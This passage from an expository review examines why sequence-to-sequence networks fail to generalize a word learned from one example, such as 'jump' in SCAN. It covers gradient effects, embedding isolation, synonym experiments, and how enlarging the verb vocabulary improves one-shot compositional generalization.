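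Learning "cautiously" is harder than learning a new noun, which can behave like a large class of familiar words. The network has to learn a sequence of four turns, insert it before every step and leave the path otherwise unchanged. A single example can leave much of this ambiguous. If the agent takes only one step in the example, its actions fit both "look both ways before each step" and "look both ways before setting off". Familiar adverbs do not show which rule is right, because each changes the path in its own way.

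Ruis and Lake found direct support for the last point. They added a single adverb to the original training data. It mirrored "cautiously", with the agent looking right before it looked left, and it produced almost all of the gain they had obtained by adding 150 adverbs. When they instead added many adverbs but none that resembled "cautiously", performance barely improved. They suspect that their networks generalize to a new adverb by relying on the most similar adverb in the training data.

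*Improved Compositional Generalization* attributes its score of zero to a similar cause. Its method keeps changing which symbol stands for which action during training, so that a pattern learned with one set of actions can carry over to another. Many training commands match the pattern for "pull while spinning" once the symbols are swapped, and the method reached 80% on that test with generated study examples. Only 0.0001% of the training data match the pattern for "cautiously", even when symbols are swapped.

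The number of similar words may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between kinds of words. COGS has 403 common nouns, while SCAN has only three other verbs that behave like "jump". "Jump" names an action too, yet one example of it was not enough for most networks. Separating the two explanations would require teaching one network a naming word and a transforming word in the same language, with equally many similar words for each, which none of these studies did.

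Three networks learned "around right" from one example, which is evidence that transforming an output is not always hard to learn. The phrase spreads four turns through the sequence of actions, much as "cautiously" does. The networks had already learned "around" and "right", and they had seen the same pattern in the opposite direction in thousands of commands with "around left".

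## Why a network trained on one example keeps the word apart

When a network trains on the command "jump", it has to output JUMP and then the symbol that ends the sequence. Its errors change the embedding of "jump", the weights of the encoder and decoder, and the output vectors. An output vector is a list of numbers that the decoder multiplies with its current state to score an action. The other 13,203 training commands keep changing these weights and the output vectors, but they provide no evidence about the embedding of "jump".

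Training therefore only has to find an embedding for "jump" that gives the correct output for one short command. That embedding doesn't need to be near those of "walk" or "run".

### What the other commands do to JUMP

At each output position, the decoder gives every action k a score sₖ = wₖ · g, where wₖ is the action's output vector and g is the decoder's state. The decoder then converts the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is −ln pₖ for the correct action. Its gradient with respect to each score is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct action and 0 for all others. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the correct action's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability and lowers every other action's score in proportion to its probability.

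JUMP is the correct output only at the first position of the bare command "jump". Training lowers its score at every position in the other commands, which need about 15 outputs each according to the grammar, counting the end symbol. In the 2018 experiment, Lake and Baroni presented these other commands about 90,000 times, so training lowered the score of JUMP at roughly 1.35 million positions and raised it at 10,000.

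These totals exaggerate the imbalance, because the changes shrink as the network improves. Once the probability of JUMP falls to 0.001 at a position where it is wrong, its gradient there is only 0.001. Similarly, once the network gives JUMP a probability of 0.99 for the bare command "jump", the gradient is −0.01, and further presentations change the network very little. This helps to explain why thousands of copies of one example did not replace varied examples.

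The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose an untrained network gives each of the seven possible outputs (six actions and the end symbol) a probability of 1/7, or about 0.14. The table shows how the first action of each of three commands would change the scores with a step size of 1, with every change calculated from these starting probabilities.

| Training command | WALK | RUN | LOOK | JUMP |
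|---|---|---|---|---|
| "walk twice" | +0.86 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| "run twice" | −0.14 | +0.86 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| "look twice" | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.86 | −0.14 |
| Total | +0.57 | +0.57 | +0.57 | −0.43 |

In the network, "twice" now counts toward the three familiar actions and against JUMP. The command "jump" on its own has the opposite effect, adding 0.86 to JUMP and subtracting 0.14 from each of the others. If the network just added up what it had learned about the two words, all four actions would tie at 0.43 for "jump twice", and a little more practice with "jump" would put JUMP ahead. The gradient on the output therefore explains only part of the failure. For the network to fail, what it learned from "jump" alone must also carry over poorly to its state after reading "jump twice".

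The same gradient acts on rare words in language models. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) separates the part that pulls a rare word's output vector towards contexts where the word is correct from the parts that push it away from other contexts. A model's word vectors can crowd into a narrow region, and the paper finds that dealing with the push from the contexts of common words solves much of this problem.

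### A wrong rule that fits the training data

The training data also fit a rule that excludes the right answers. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* points out that a network can easily learn that a command with more than one word never produces JUMP. This is true of every training example, and learning it may reduce the error quickly. A network that followed this rule could apply "twice" correctly to other verbs and still answer "jump twice" with WALK WALK.

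One composed command is enough to contradict the rule. If the network gives JUMP a probability of 0.001 at the start of "jump twice", the gradient is −0.999, close to its maximum magnitude, so the first presentation has a strong effect. This fits the steep rise in accuracy that Bastings and colleagues found after adding a single composed command.

It is less clear how closely networks follow the rule. Ali's small Transformers got no composed "jump" command entirely right, but 49% to 57% of their individual outputs were correct. JUMP makes up about 28% of the correct actions in this test, so a network that failed only on JUMP would have scored around 72%, and Ali's networks must have made other errors too. Without weight decay, the share of correct outputs peaked at about 60% a third of the way through training and then fell to 49%, so longer training on the same data worsened performance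 on the new combinations.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, tested a different wrong rule, that any command containing "jump" produces a single JUMP, by comparing how easily networks learned it and the correct rule. After the normal training, they revealed each rule's answers to the test commands in blocks of 1,024. They measured the network's prediction error on each block before retraining with that block included, then added up the errors. A lower total means the rule is easier for the network to learn.

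| Network | Total error, correct rule (thousands) | Total error, single JUMP (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 8.3 | 45.0 |
| LSTM with attention | 9.1 | 34.8 |
| Transformer | 7.3 | 23.7 |
| Convolutional network, widest window | 1.8 | 24.3 |

Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that a preference for memorizing does not explain why the networks fail on SCAN. However, the network has already trained on composed "jump" commands before the later blocks in this measurement, so the totals partly reflect how fast it learns from more examples. The result also doesn't show which wrong rule the networks learn first. The LSTMs and Transformers scored close to 0% under both of the rules Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared, and an answer such as WALK WALK is wrong under both.

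The preference may depend on the task. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained Transformers on a smaller language with 40 symbols and "thrice" as the only modifier. The training data included every symbol alone and 36 of them with "thrice". In 82% of the runs, the network ignored "thrice" for all four remaining symbols and produced a single output for each.

### Where "jump" ends up inside the network

Lake and Baroni looked for more direct evidence in the list of numbers the encoder produces as its final summary of each command. They compared these lists by their cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the closest training commands for four example commands, using the two-layer LSTM that almost never carried out commands combining "jump" with other words.

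| Command | Closest training command | Cosine | Second closest | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "run" | "look" | 0.73 | "walk" | 0.65 |
| "jump" | "run" | 0.15 | "walk" | 0.13 |
| "run twice" | "look twice" | 0.72 | "run twice and look opposite right thrice" | 0.65 |
| "jump twice" | "walk and walk" | 0.19 | "run and walk" | 0.16 |

The network had grouped "run" with the other verbs, but "jump" was not close to anything else. The word itself was not the cause, because when the same kind of network trained on a random sample of all commands, in which "jump" appeared in many combinations, the neighbours of "jump" followed the same pattern as those of "run".

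Because "jump" is isolated, the encoder doesn't learn how to process "twice" after it. The summary of "run twice" is f(h, w), where h is the summary after "run" and w is the embedding of "twice". Training adjusts f to work for the values of h that occur before "twice", such as those after "walk", "run" and "look". These three are close together, so an adjustment made for one also helps with the others. The summary after "jump" is far from them, and no training example had "twice" after "jump", so nothing determines what f should produce there. The resulting summary of "jump twice" had no close neighbours, and the decoder could not recover the right actions from it.

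The cosines come from a single trained network, the one with the median score among its runs, and they show only that isolation and failure occurred together. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* supports the link with a proof, although for a different kind of network. That network has two embeddings for each word. The syntax embedding determines which word of the command the decoder attends to at each step, and the meaning embedding determines which action it then produces. The paper proves that if the network gets all its training commands right, and both kinds of embedding carry as little information as this allows, all four verbs must have the same syntax embedding. Replacing "run" with "jump" then leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and the network gets every test command right.

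The bare command can be enough in this case because "walk", "run" and "look" also occur alone. All of them require the network to attend to the only word and produce its action, so a separate syntax embedding for "jump" would be redundant. Bastings and colleagues write that the training data contain no evidence that "jump" is a verb, but this seems too strong, since only verbs can be one-word commands in SCAN. An ordinary network has no comparable pressure to remove redundant distinctions, so it can get "jump" right while treating it as a special case.

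### Why "turn left" escapes

"Turn left" also appeared only alone in training, but the network used it in new combinations with high accuracy. Lake and Baroni attributed this to its action, LTURN, being familiar from other commands. By a count from the grammar, LTURN appears in the answers to 13,146 of the other 19,701 training commands. For "walk left and jump left", for example, the network has to produce LTURN in two different positions. The gradient raises the score of LTURN in all these contexts, and the decoder learns what can come before and after it. A rule that excluded LTURN from the answers to longer commands would not fit the training data.

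The words in "turn left" are familiar too. The training set includes "turn right twice", "turn opposite left" and "walk left twice", so the encoder has learned to process "turn" and "left" with modifiers. "Jump", by contrast, is new as a word and as an action. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of familiar output from that of familiar input.

A further result from Bastings and colleagues helps to rule out the order of actions in training as the main reason the decoder failed on "jump". In training, JUMP was only ever followed by the end of the sequence. If the decoder failed because it had learned this pattern, accuracy should improve when it no longer receives its previous action. Removing this connection raised the average accuracy of the GRU with attention from 59.1% to 90.8% on "turn left", but lowered it to almost zero on "jump". The learned order of actions may therefore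 explain some of the errors on "turn left".

### A failure to compose or a failure to learn the word

Loula and colleagues, two of whom had designed the original test, argued that the "jump" result may reflect a failure to learn a useful embedding quickly more than a failure of composition. On this view, the network may be able to apply "twice" to a verb, but it fails here because one example has not given "jump" an embedding that the network can treat as a verb.

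Their own results support this explanation for "jump". One type of LSTM almost always failed when it had seen "jump" only alone. After seeing "jump" in thousands of other combinations, the same type handled "jump around right" almost perfectly. With a well-trained embedding, it could use "jump" in a construction it had seen only with other verbs. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* also supports the explanation. The paper tested an LSTM with an added component that translates individual words directly into output symbols. Most versions reached 99% on "jump" in at least one run, which suggests that the rest of the network could already handle the modifiers.

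But a poor embedding can't explain why the network failed when no verb had appeared with "around right" in training, since every word in those commands was familiar. The embedding objection convincingly explains the result of the "jump" test, but it does not show that the networks had learned general rules for combining words.

A competing rule may explain both cases. In the "around right" experiment, "around" appeared in training only with "left", so the data also fit a rule that "around" means turning left four times. Whenever the network processed "around" in training, the gradient raised the score of LTURN and lowered that of RTURN at the turns. This might have caused the network's stray left turn in "walk around right". This is an inference from the experiment's design, since Loula and colleagues did not examine the gradients.

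### Unseen symbols in Transformers

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) report a related mechanism in Transformers. They trained ten-layer networks to solve logic puzzles of the form "If A then B. A. Is B true?", writing out their reasoning before answering. They then replaced the variable names with symbols that had never occurred in training. The standard network failed even when only one name was new. In its written reasoning, it either left out the unseen symbol or wrote a familiar one instead, which showed that it had learned not to produce the unseen symbol.

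A second problem arose when several names were new. Training only lowers the score of a symbol that is never the correct answer, and it does so in almost the same way for any two such symbols. Lazić and colleagues proved for a simple form of training that each step multiplies the distance between the two symbols' output vectors by at most 1 − λη + ηr²p. Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the maximum length of the network's final state, and p is the highest probability the network still gives either symbol on the training data. Once r²p falls below λ, this bound is less than 1 and the vectors move closer together. In these Transformers, the same vectors also served as the input embeddings, so the network could barely tell the new names apart.

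Lazić and colleagues tested this explanation by either freezing all embeddings at their random starting values or resetting them every 100 steps during training. Freezing let all the networks generalize to unseen names. Resetting also worked if the network had trained on enough different names or had an added mechanism for copying symbols from its input. The explanation is still incomplete, because freezing only the embeddings of the variable names should have been enough but worked less well than freezing all of them.

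Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, shows signs of the same collapse in its 99 symbols reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the embeddings of these unused symbols was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for symbols in use. The effect was weaker in the largest model, where the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. With further training on logic puzzles, the smallest model took about 5,000 steps to reach roughly 90% accuracy when the variable names were unused symbols, and fewer than 500 when they were ordinary adjectives or letters. Part of this gap may reflect the model's earlier experience with adjectives and letters.

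These findings apply only partly to "jump". JUMP does occur in training, so some updates to its output vector make JUMP more likely, and there is no second new action whose vector it could converge with. The closer parallel is that the network learns not to produce a symbol in contexts where it was never correct.

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) examines a small Transformer that avoids this problem. Its input contains study examples that assign colours to letters, such as A = red, and show how a function rearranges the colours of two other letters. The network then applies the function to a new pair of letters, which it did correctly in 98% of 2,000 new tests.

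Tang and colleagues traced this ability to a series of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that pass information between positions. If A is the third symbol in the question, the heads attach the label "third" to A in the study examples and then to its colour, red. Other heads use the function's example to determine which position should supply the next colour. The decoder then retrieves and outputs the colour with that label. When the researchers disabled the heads that pass on the labels, the information about position disappeared from the later steps.

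The Transformer treats a symbol's role separately from its identity, so it can use "third" in the same way whether the colour is red or pink. The LSTM trained on SCAN had no such separation for "jump". But the Transformer also had much easier conditions. It trained on 10,000 small tasks in which the pairing of letters and colours kept changing, so it had practised producing the colours in many patterns, while the LSTM had only produced JUMP in response to a single command.

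## Linking a new word to one the network already knows

Recurrent networks that failed on "jump" used "turn left" correctly in about 90% of its new combinations, and Lake and Baroni left such successes for future research to explain. To explain them, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisit Systematic Generalization via Meaningful Learning* that a network can learn a new expression from one example if training connects it to a familiar expression with the same meaning. "Turn left and walk", for instance, produces the same actions as "walk left", which appeared in many combinations during training. To test this, they gave SCAN's verbs new synonyms.

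### Forty new words for four old actions

Shi and colleagues made ten new words for each of the four verbs by adding a number to the verb. "Jump_0", for example, means the same as "jump". The network does not use a word's letters, so the similar spelling does not help it.

SCAN has 7,707 commands that contain "jump", so replacing "jump" with "jump_0" gives 7,707 new commands. Adding forty new words this way increases the dataset from 20,910 commands to 329,190. Shi and colleagues randomly put 80% of these in the training set and the rest in the test set, then dropped the training commands in which a new word occurred twice. That left 235,002 training commands, including roughly 5,500 for each new word.

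The researchers then kept removing commands with the new words, retraining the networks each time, until each new word had a single example. That brought the training set back to about 16,736 commands, the size it would have had without any new words. They did this with an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a Transformer, all trained from scratch.

With one example per new word, the LSTM still carried out 99.92% of the test commands correctly. The other two networks also stayed close to the accuracy they had reached with thousands of examples per word. Accuracy on "jump_0" therefore hardly depends on the number of examples, whereas Lake and Baroni found that accuracy on "jump" rose steeply with more examples. That one example appeared 640 times in training, or 320 times for the convolutional network.

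### A shared sentence or a dictionary entry

Shi and colleagues linked the new word to the known one in two ways. The first was to train the network on the same command with each word. For example, "jump_0 twice" and "jump twice" both have the answer JUMP JUMP. The second was to add a dictionary entry, in which "jump_0" appears alone with the answer JUMP, just as "jump" does. Shi and colleagues describe this entry as a rule, but the network trains on it as it does on any other command.

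For a closer comparison of the two methods, they trained networks on the whole of SCAN plus one example of each new word. The test set contained the other 7,706 commands for each word, or 308,240 in all. They also made the task harder by removing related commands with the known words:

- For words introduced in a sentence, they removed "jump twice" and its three counterparts, so that "jump_0 twice" no longer had an exact partner. In a further version, they removed all 18 two-word commands, such as "jump left".
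- For words introduced by a dictionary entry, they removed the bare commands "jump", "walk", "run" and "look".

They repeated these experiments on two sets of English questions paired with queries in SQL, a language for searching databases. GEO contains questions about US geography, such as "how many people in new york city", and ADV contains questions about university courses. The new words are names from a known class. GEO has 105 of them, including "houston city", which the network is given either in the question "how many people in houston city" or in an entry that pairs it with the symbol CITY_NAME.

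The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Test set and network | Sentence | Sentence, exact partner removed | Sentence, all partners of that length removed | Dictionary entry | Dictionary entry, known word's entry removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, LSTM | 99.95 | 99.85 | 99.80 | 98.27 | 95.39 |
| SCAN, convolutional | 99.85 | 99.52 | 97.57 | 99.96 | 96.66 |
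| SCAN, Transformer | 97.35 | 96.86 | 96.38 | 91.94 | 91.26 |
| GEO, LSTM | 44.95 | 43.27 | 36.77 | 13.61 | 7.76 |
| GEO, convolutional | 69.46 | 51.20 | 48.58 | 4.85 | 4.04 |
| GEO, Transformer | 45.93 | 44.59 | 36.93 | 36.38 | 31.57 |
| ADV, LSTM | 36.18 | 35.69 | 35.45 | 12.84 | 12.66 |
| ADV, convolutional | 45.08 | 42.14 | 41.37 | 32.33 | 23.58 |
| ADV, Transformer | 42.59 | 41.28 | 38.88 | 47.43 | 43.24 |

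These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text presents the convolutional network's drop from 32.33% to 23.58% as a GEO result, but the tables list it under ADV.

On SCAN, the harder conditions were only slightly harder because they removed just 4 or 18 of about 20,900 training commands. By a count from the grammar, "jump twice" was still part of 406 longer commands, such as "jump twice and walk". The small drops in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of how much the network depends on related sentences.

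GEO provides better evidence on this point. When Shi and colleagues removed four questions, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 69% to 51%, which suggests it relied on the matching sentence to interpret the new name. The other two networks lost less than two points, well within the variation between their runs.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores on GEO and ADV to the greater complexity of real questions and queries, but that can only be part of the reason. In the sentence condition, the networks got 77% to 92% of the GEO training items right and made many more errors once a new name replaced a familiar one. On real questions, one example was often not enough for the networks to link the new name to the familiar one.

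Sentences worked better than dictionary entries in seven of the nine comparisons. The largest gap by far was for the convolutional network on GEO, which scored 69% with sentences and 5% with entries. One plausible reason is that a GEO entry is very different from the task. The entry for "houston city" has a single symbol as its output, while a question about Houston requires a whole query, in which the name also determines whether to search the table of cities or the table of states. In SCAN, by contrast, a verb on its own is an ordinary command, so its entry is already an example of the task.

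Shi and colleagues also varied the number of words, using dictionary entries and the LSTM on SCAN. Accuracy improved as they increased the number of known verbs with new synonyms from one to four. It stayed high when they gave each verb up to 20 new synonyms.

### Dictionary entries in machine translation

Shi and colleagues then added dictionary entries to the training data of ordinary translation systems. They used Google Translate to produce about 145,000 word pairs for English and German and 110,000 for English and French. Every system they tried improved by 0.2 to 0.8 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations.

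The gains are consistent but small, and they are weak evidence that the networks linked synonyms. The German dictionary was nearly as large as the original training set of 160,000 sentence pairs, and it came from a much stronger translation system. The extra vocabulary could have helped even if the networks never connected one synonym with another.

### Answers the network had already learned

When the training set includes all of SCAN, it contains the correct answer to every test command, which makes the near-perfect scores on SCAN less surprising. "Jump_0 around left twice" has the same answer as "jump around left twice", so a network that treats the two verbs alike can repeat an answer it has learned, without having to put actions together in a new way.

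Learning "jump_0" is more like learning "turn left" than learning "jump", because the network has already practised the action, JUMP, in other commands. It is even easier than learning "turn left", since JUMP has appeared in every combination the grammar allows.

The dictionary condition lets us estimate how much this matters. "Jump" in the 2018 test and "jump_0" here each have one training example, a single word paired with JUMP. The main difference is whether other commands also produce JUMP. The next table compares the results from earlier studies with those of Shi and colleagues.

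| Network trained from scratch | "Jump" alone, action new (%) | "Jump_0" alone, action familiar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with attention | 1.2 to 12.5 | 98.3 |
| Convolutional | 69.2 | 99.96 |
| Standard Transformer | 1.0 to 3.4 | 91.9 |

The networks in the two columns differ in size and training, so this is not a controlled comparison. Shi and colleagues could have made it controlled by also training their own networks on a new word with a new action, but they did not. Still, the gap is more than 85 points for two of the three designs, which is probably too large for those differences to explain.

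An earlier draft of the work, *Synonymous Generalization in Sequence-to-Sequence Recurrent Networks* (Shi, 2020), states the limitation, concluding that the training and test commands "should have the same target output". The draft used commands for a robot that moves between coloured rooms, such as "go to the red room", each paired with a logical formula. Shi added two new words for each of the four colours and removed every command containing them from the training set. The network got 49% of the test commands right. With eight dictionary entries, one for each new word, it got 96% right, compared with almost 100% when it trained on thousands of commands with the new words.

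In that experiment, "pink" and "orange" both stood for red, because both had the output R. The network had no access to the colours themselves, so two words were synonyms if they had the same output, whatever they mean in English.

### Whether the network treats the words as synonyms

High accuracy does not prove that a network has connected two words, because the network could have learned separately that "jump" and "jump_0" each mean JUMP. Shi and colleagues inferred the connection from accuracy and did not compare the words' embeddings.

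Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) had already devised a way to tell these possibilities apart in *Compositionality decomposed*. They trained networks on an artificial language of instructions for editing strings, in which "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and added synonyms for four of the instructions, such as "repeat_syn" for "repeat". Like "twice" in SCAN, these words transform the output rather than name a piece of it.

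In one version, a word and its synonym were equally common. In a harder version, the synonym appeared in only 0.1% of the training items, or about 85, and always as the only instruction in the command. Hupkes and colleagues then swapped the words in test commands and checked whether the network gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

A network's errors are the most informative evidence of whether it has linked two words. A network that treats the words as the same should make the same mistake with both, which we would not expect if it had learned each word separately.

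| Network | Same answer, synonym equally common (%) | Same answer, synonym rare (%) | Same answer when at least one was wrong, synonym rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 80 | 60 | 14 |
| Convolutional | 95 | 58 | 9 |
| Transformer | 98 | 90 | 34 |

Hupkes and colleagues concluded that none of the networks treated the rare words as true synonyms, though the networks had learned some similarity. In the LSTM, the average cosine between the embeddings of a word and its rare synonym was 0.67, compared with 0.04 between different instructions. The cosine was about the same for common synonyms (0.64), yet the LSTM was much more consistent with those, so similar embeddings are evidently not enough for a network to use two words in the same way.

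This result limits how far the SCAN finding extends. With about 85 examples, the networks handled a new synonym for an instruction less reliably than Shi and colleagues' networks handled a new verb with one example. Several differences could explain this. The editing language is harder because its instructions can be nested, and the rare synonyms never appeared in a nested command during training.

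*The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) swapped British and American terms, such as "doughnut" and "donut", and checked whether the translation stayed the same. This check would be more direct evidence on translation than a gain in BLEU.

### Old meanings and new meanings

A new word can have a meaning the network already knows or a new one. "Jump_0" means the same as "jump", for which the network already produces the right actions in every context. "Dax" in the original thought experiment has a new meaning, so the learner knows what "twice" does but has never daxed twice.

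Shi and colleagues describe words like "jump_0" as novel concepts and present their findings as evidence against the view that networks are inherently poor at systematic generalization. Their results show that a network trained from scratch can learn from one example a synonym for a verb it already knows, and use it in thousands of commands, at least in a language as simple as SCAN. A shortage of examples is therefore not enough to explain the failure on "jump", because "jump_0" had just as few.

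The evidence on members of a known class is weaker and narrower. In GEO, the network only has to recognize that "houston city" is a city, because the query contains CITY_NAME whichever city the question is about. In the original data behind GEO, a query about New York contains the name "new york", so a system has to identify the place as well as its type. Shi and colleagues raised accuracy on the original data by about five points by adding entries that paired each name with itself. However, they replaced any word missing from the original training set with a marker for unknown words, so the gain cannot come from learning new names.

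In other experiments, words were much harder to learn from one example when they had their own output. In COGS, "hedgehog" has its own symbol, and Lake and Baroni translated their invented word "daxy" into an invented French word, "daxiste". However, familiar outputs do not guarantee success. Networks failed on "cautiously" in gSCAN, although the word only requires familiar turns in a new pattern.

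The synonym experiments do not settle whether a network can learn a new meaning from one example and then use the word freely in new combinations. They suggest that when a network succeeds after one example, it is useful to check whether it could already do what the new word calls for.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an informal experiment in which researchers trained an embedding for one new word in a small version of the language model Gemma 3 and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they then asked for an answer of the kind the new word named, the model replied in a single sentence. When they asked for synonyms of the word, the model's list included "lack", and putting "lack" in the prompt also affected its answers. Training on behaviour alone had linked the new word to a known one that few people would have chosen. But the model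 could already write one-sentence answers, so the new word was another way to prompt an ability it already had.

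## How the rest of the vocabulary changes what one example teaches

The synonym experiments suggest that "jump" is hard to learn because its action is new, but that comparison involved networks that differed in size and training. Patel and colleagues tested the idea more directly. Their only change to the original "jump" data was to replace JUMP with WALK in every answer, so the word still had only one training example but its action was familiar. A Transformer trained on this data carried out almost all of the composed commands correctly.

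In the main experiments, "jump" keeps its own action and its single example while the rest of the vocabulary grows. One example was enough for the network to use a word in new combinations, even when the word's action was also new, if the network had been trained on enough other verbs in combinations.

### More verbs in a training set of the same size

Patel and colleagues added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to SCAN. Each new verb has its own action and follows the same grammar as "walk". Like "jump", each appears by itself in training, but it also appears in composed commands. The test stays the same. To keep the training set from growing, they removed commands with the original verbs as they added commands with the new ones.

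With 100 verbs, this leaves about 130 training items per verb. A version of SCAN with that many verbs has about nine million commands, counting from the grammar, so the network trains on roughly 0.15% of them. The original training set, by contrast, left out only composed commands with "jump". Even so, as the number of verbs grew, accuracy on "jump" rose to nearly perfect for both LSTMs and Transformers.

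The method also works for several new words at once. When Patel and colleagues added nine more verbs that appeared only alone, their best Transformer was right on 94.5% of 77,060 composed commands across the ten words.

In an experiment with COGS, Patel and colleagues kept the training set at 2,500 sentences but varied how many of 129 other words it contained. With fewer of these words, a Transformer did worse on new words that had appeared in training only in isolation. This effect may partly explain why Transformers have done better on new words in COGS than on "jump".

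Three other studies added specific numbers of verbs and measured accuracy on "jump". Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, created up to five new versions of each familiar verb, such as "walk0" with the action WALK0. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, extended this to 200 versions of each. Moisio and colleagues added up to 90 nonsense verbs to their variant of SCAN. The table gives the results for Transformers trained from scratch.

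| Study | Size of training set | No added verbs | Up to 15 added verbs | 60 or more added verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | grows | 3% | 22% with 3, 77% with 6, 63% with 15 | not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | grows | 3% | 77% with 6 | 99.7% with 60, 99.9% with 600 |
| Moisio and colleagues | nearly constant | 0–3% | 3–14% with 10 | 76–93% with 90 |

Adding six verbs produced most of the gain in two of the studies, but adding ten produced little in the third. The growing training sets may explain some of this difference, and the networks and languages differed too. Accuracy also varied by about 15 percentage points between runs in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, so the drop from 77% to 63% is little evidence of a real decline. The LSTMs in that experiment did much worse, getting only 3.3% of the "jump" commands right even with 15 added verbs.

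### Fewer examples of more verbs

In a training set of fixed size, every added verb leaves fewer examples for the others. Patel and colleagues studied this trade-off by varying the number of verbs and the number of examples per verb separately. The more verbs they included, the fewer examples the Transformer needed in total. In the best case, it did well on "jump" after training on about 2,000 examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

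However, the examples cannot be spread too unevenly across verbs. Patel and colleagues' networks still generalized well when the number of composed commands increased from verb to verb, either linearly (1, 2, 3 and so on) or quadratically (1, 4, 9 and so on). They had trouble generalizing from a much more skewed training set, in which 10% of the verbs had 500 composed commands each, 30% had ten, and 60% had just one. A verb with one composed command evidently adds little, even though the training set also includes that verb on its own.

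Moisio and colleagues found a similar trade-off between verbs and other parts of the language when they varied the number of verbs and the number of phrase types, such as "opposite left". Adding 90 phrase types raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% with ten added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% with 90 added verbs, because it left fewer examples of each verb.

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of verbs separately from the amount of training data in the "around right" test. Adding verbs without enlarging the training set raised accuracy from 73% to 96%, and enlarging it as well raised accuracy to 99%. They made the same comparison with GeoQuery, a set of real questions about US geography, by adding place names. Adding names without enlarging the training set slightly lowered accuracy, from 45.9% to 43.6%, while adding both names and data raised it to 47.9%. Real questions vary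 in many ways besides the names in them, so a wider vocabulary can solve only part of the problem.

The kind of example matters too. Zhou and colleagues built a version of SCAN with 200 verbs and no limit on how many times a command could use "and" or "after". Accuracy on "jump" was 17% when training commands could have up to 500 words, and 47% when they could have at most 62. Having many verbs therefore doesn't guarantee success if the network has to learn them from long, complicated commands.

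### Learning "jump" from a sentence

Children often learn a word from its use in a sentence, without a separate explanation. Patel and colleagues tested this by replacing the bare command "jump" with one composed command. The simplest was "jump twice" and the longest was "jump around left and walk opposite left twice". Accuracy on other "jump" commands was close to zero with the three original verbs and nearly perfect with 100 verbs.

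With three verbs, the networks scored low even though "jump twice" contradicts the wrong rule that JUMP never appears in longer commands, so that rule cannot fully explain the original failure. Bastings and colleagues' best network did much better with one composed command, but it had also trained on "jump" by itself.

### How the embedding of "jump" changes

Adding verbs to the vocabulary brings the embedding of "jump" closer to those of the other verbs. Patel and colleagues found this in both LSTMs and Transformers, using three measures of distance, including the cosine. When the embeddings are closer, the network is more likely to process "jump" the way it processes "walk".

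Zhou and colleagues compared the embeddings along the direction in which the network's whole vocabulary varied most:

| Training data | "Jump" | "Walk" | "Look" | "Run" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verbs only | −0.84 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 20 new versions of each verb | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

With the original vocabulary, the embedding of "jump" was well outside the range of the other three verbs. With the larger vocabulary, it was just below "look". Patel and colleagues suggest this shift as a possible reason for the improvement, but they did not test whether moving the embedding alone would be enough to produce it.

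Adding verbs to the vocabulary also changed the network's errors. Jiang and colleagues counted how often their Transformers produced the right pattern of actions with the wrong verb, such as the actions for "walk left twice" in response to "jump left twice". This happened on 23% of the test commands with the original vocabulary and on 0.5% with 15 added verbs. Wrong patterns also became less common, but they still occurred on 36% of the commands, down from 74%.

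Accuracy on "jump" tended to fall as Patel and colleagues made the networks' embeddings and internal layers bigger, adjusting the other training settings for each size. All of these networks still did nearly perfectly on a random split of SCAN. Patel and colleagues suggest that a large network can simply memorize such a small training set. The effect was weaker when the training set contained more verbs.

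### Keeping what the other verbs taught

Patel and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn from many verbs first and then apply what it had learned to a training set with only a few. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then on the original SCAN training set, in which "jump" appears only alone and three other verbs appear in combinations.

When all the weights could change in the second stage, the network generalized very poorly to composed "jump" commands. Patel and colleagues then froze the encoder and decoder after the first stage, so that only the embeddings and the output layer could change. The network now got almost all of the commands right.

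Their explanation is that freezing simplifies the task, because the network only has to give the new verbs embeddings that fit the processing it has already learned. In an unfrozen network, the encoder and decoder can also change, and they can fit the second training set by treating "jump" as a special case. The poor result suggests that they did, although Patel and colleagues did not examine how the weights changed.

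The embedding of "jump" has to be free to move so that it can get close to those of other verbs. In contrast, freezing the embeddings helped Lazić and colleagues because they needed to keep those of unused symbols apart.

### Why three verbs may be too few

The only evidence that "jump" belongs to the same class as "walk", "run" and "look" is that all four can be commands on their own. Those three other verbs give only three examples of a word that can stand alone and also combine with "twice" or "around left", while 100 verbs would give 100 examples without exception.

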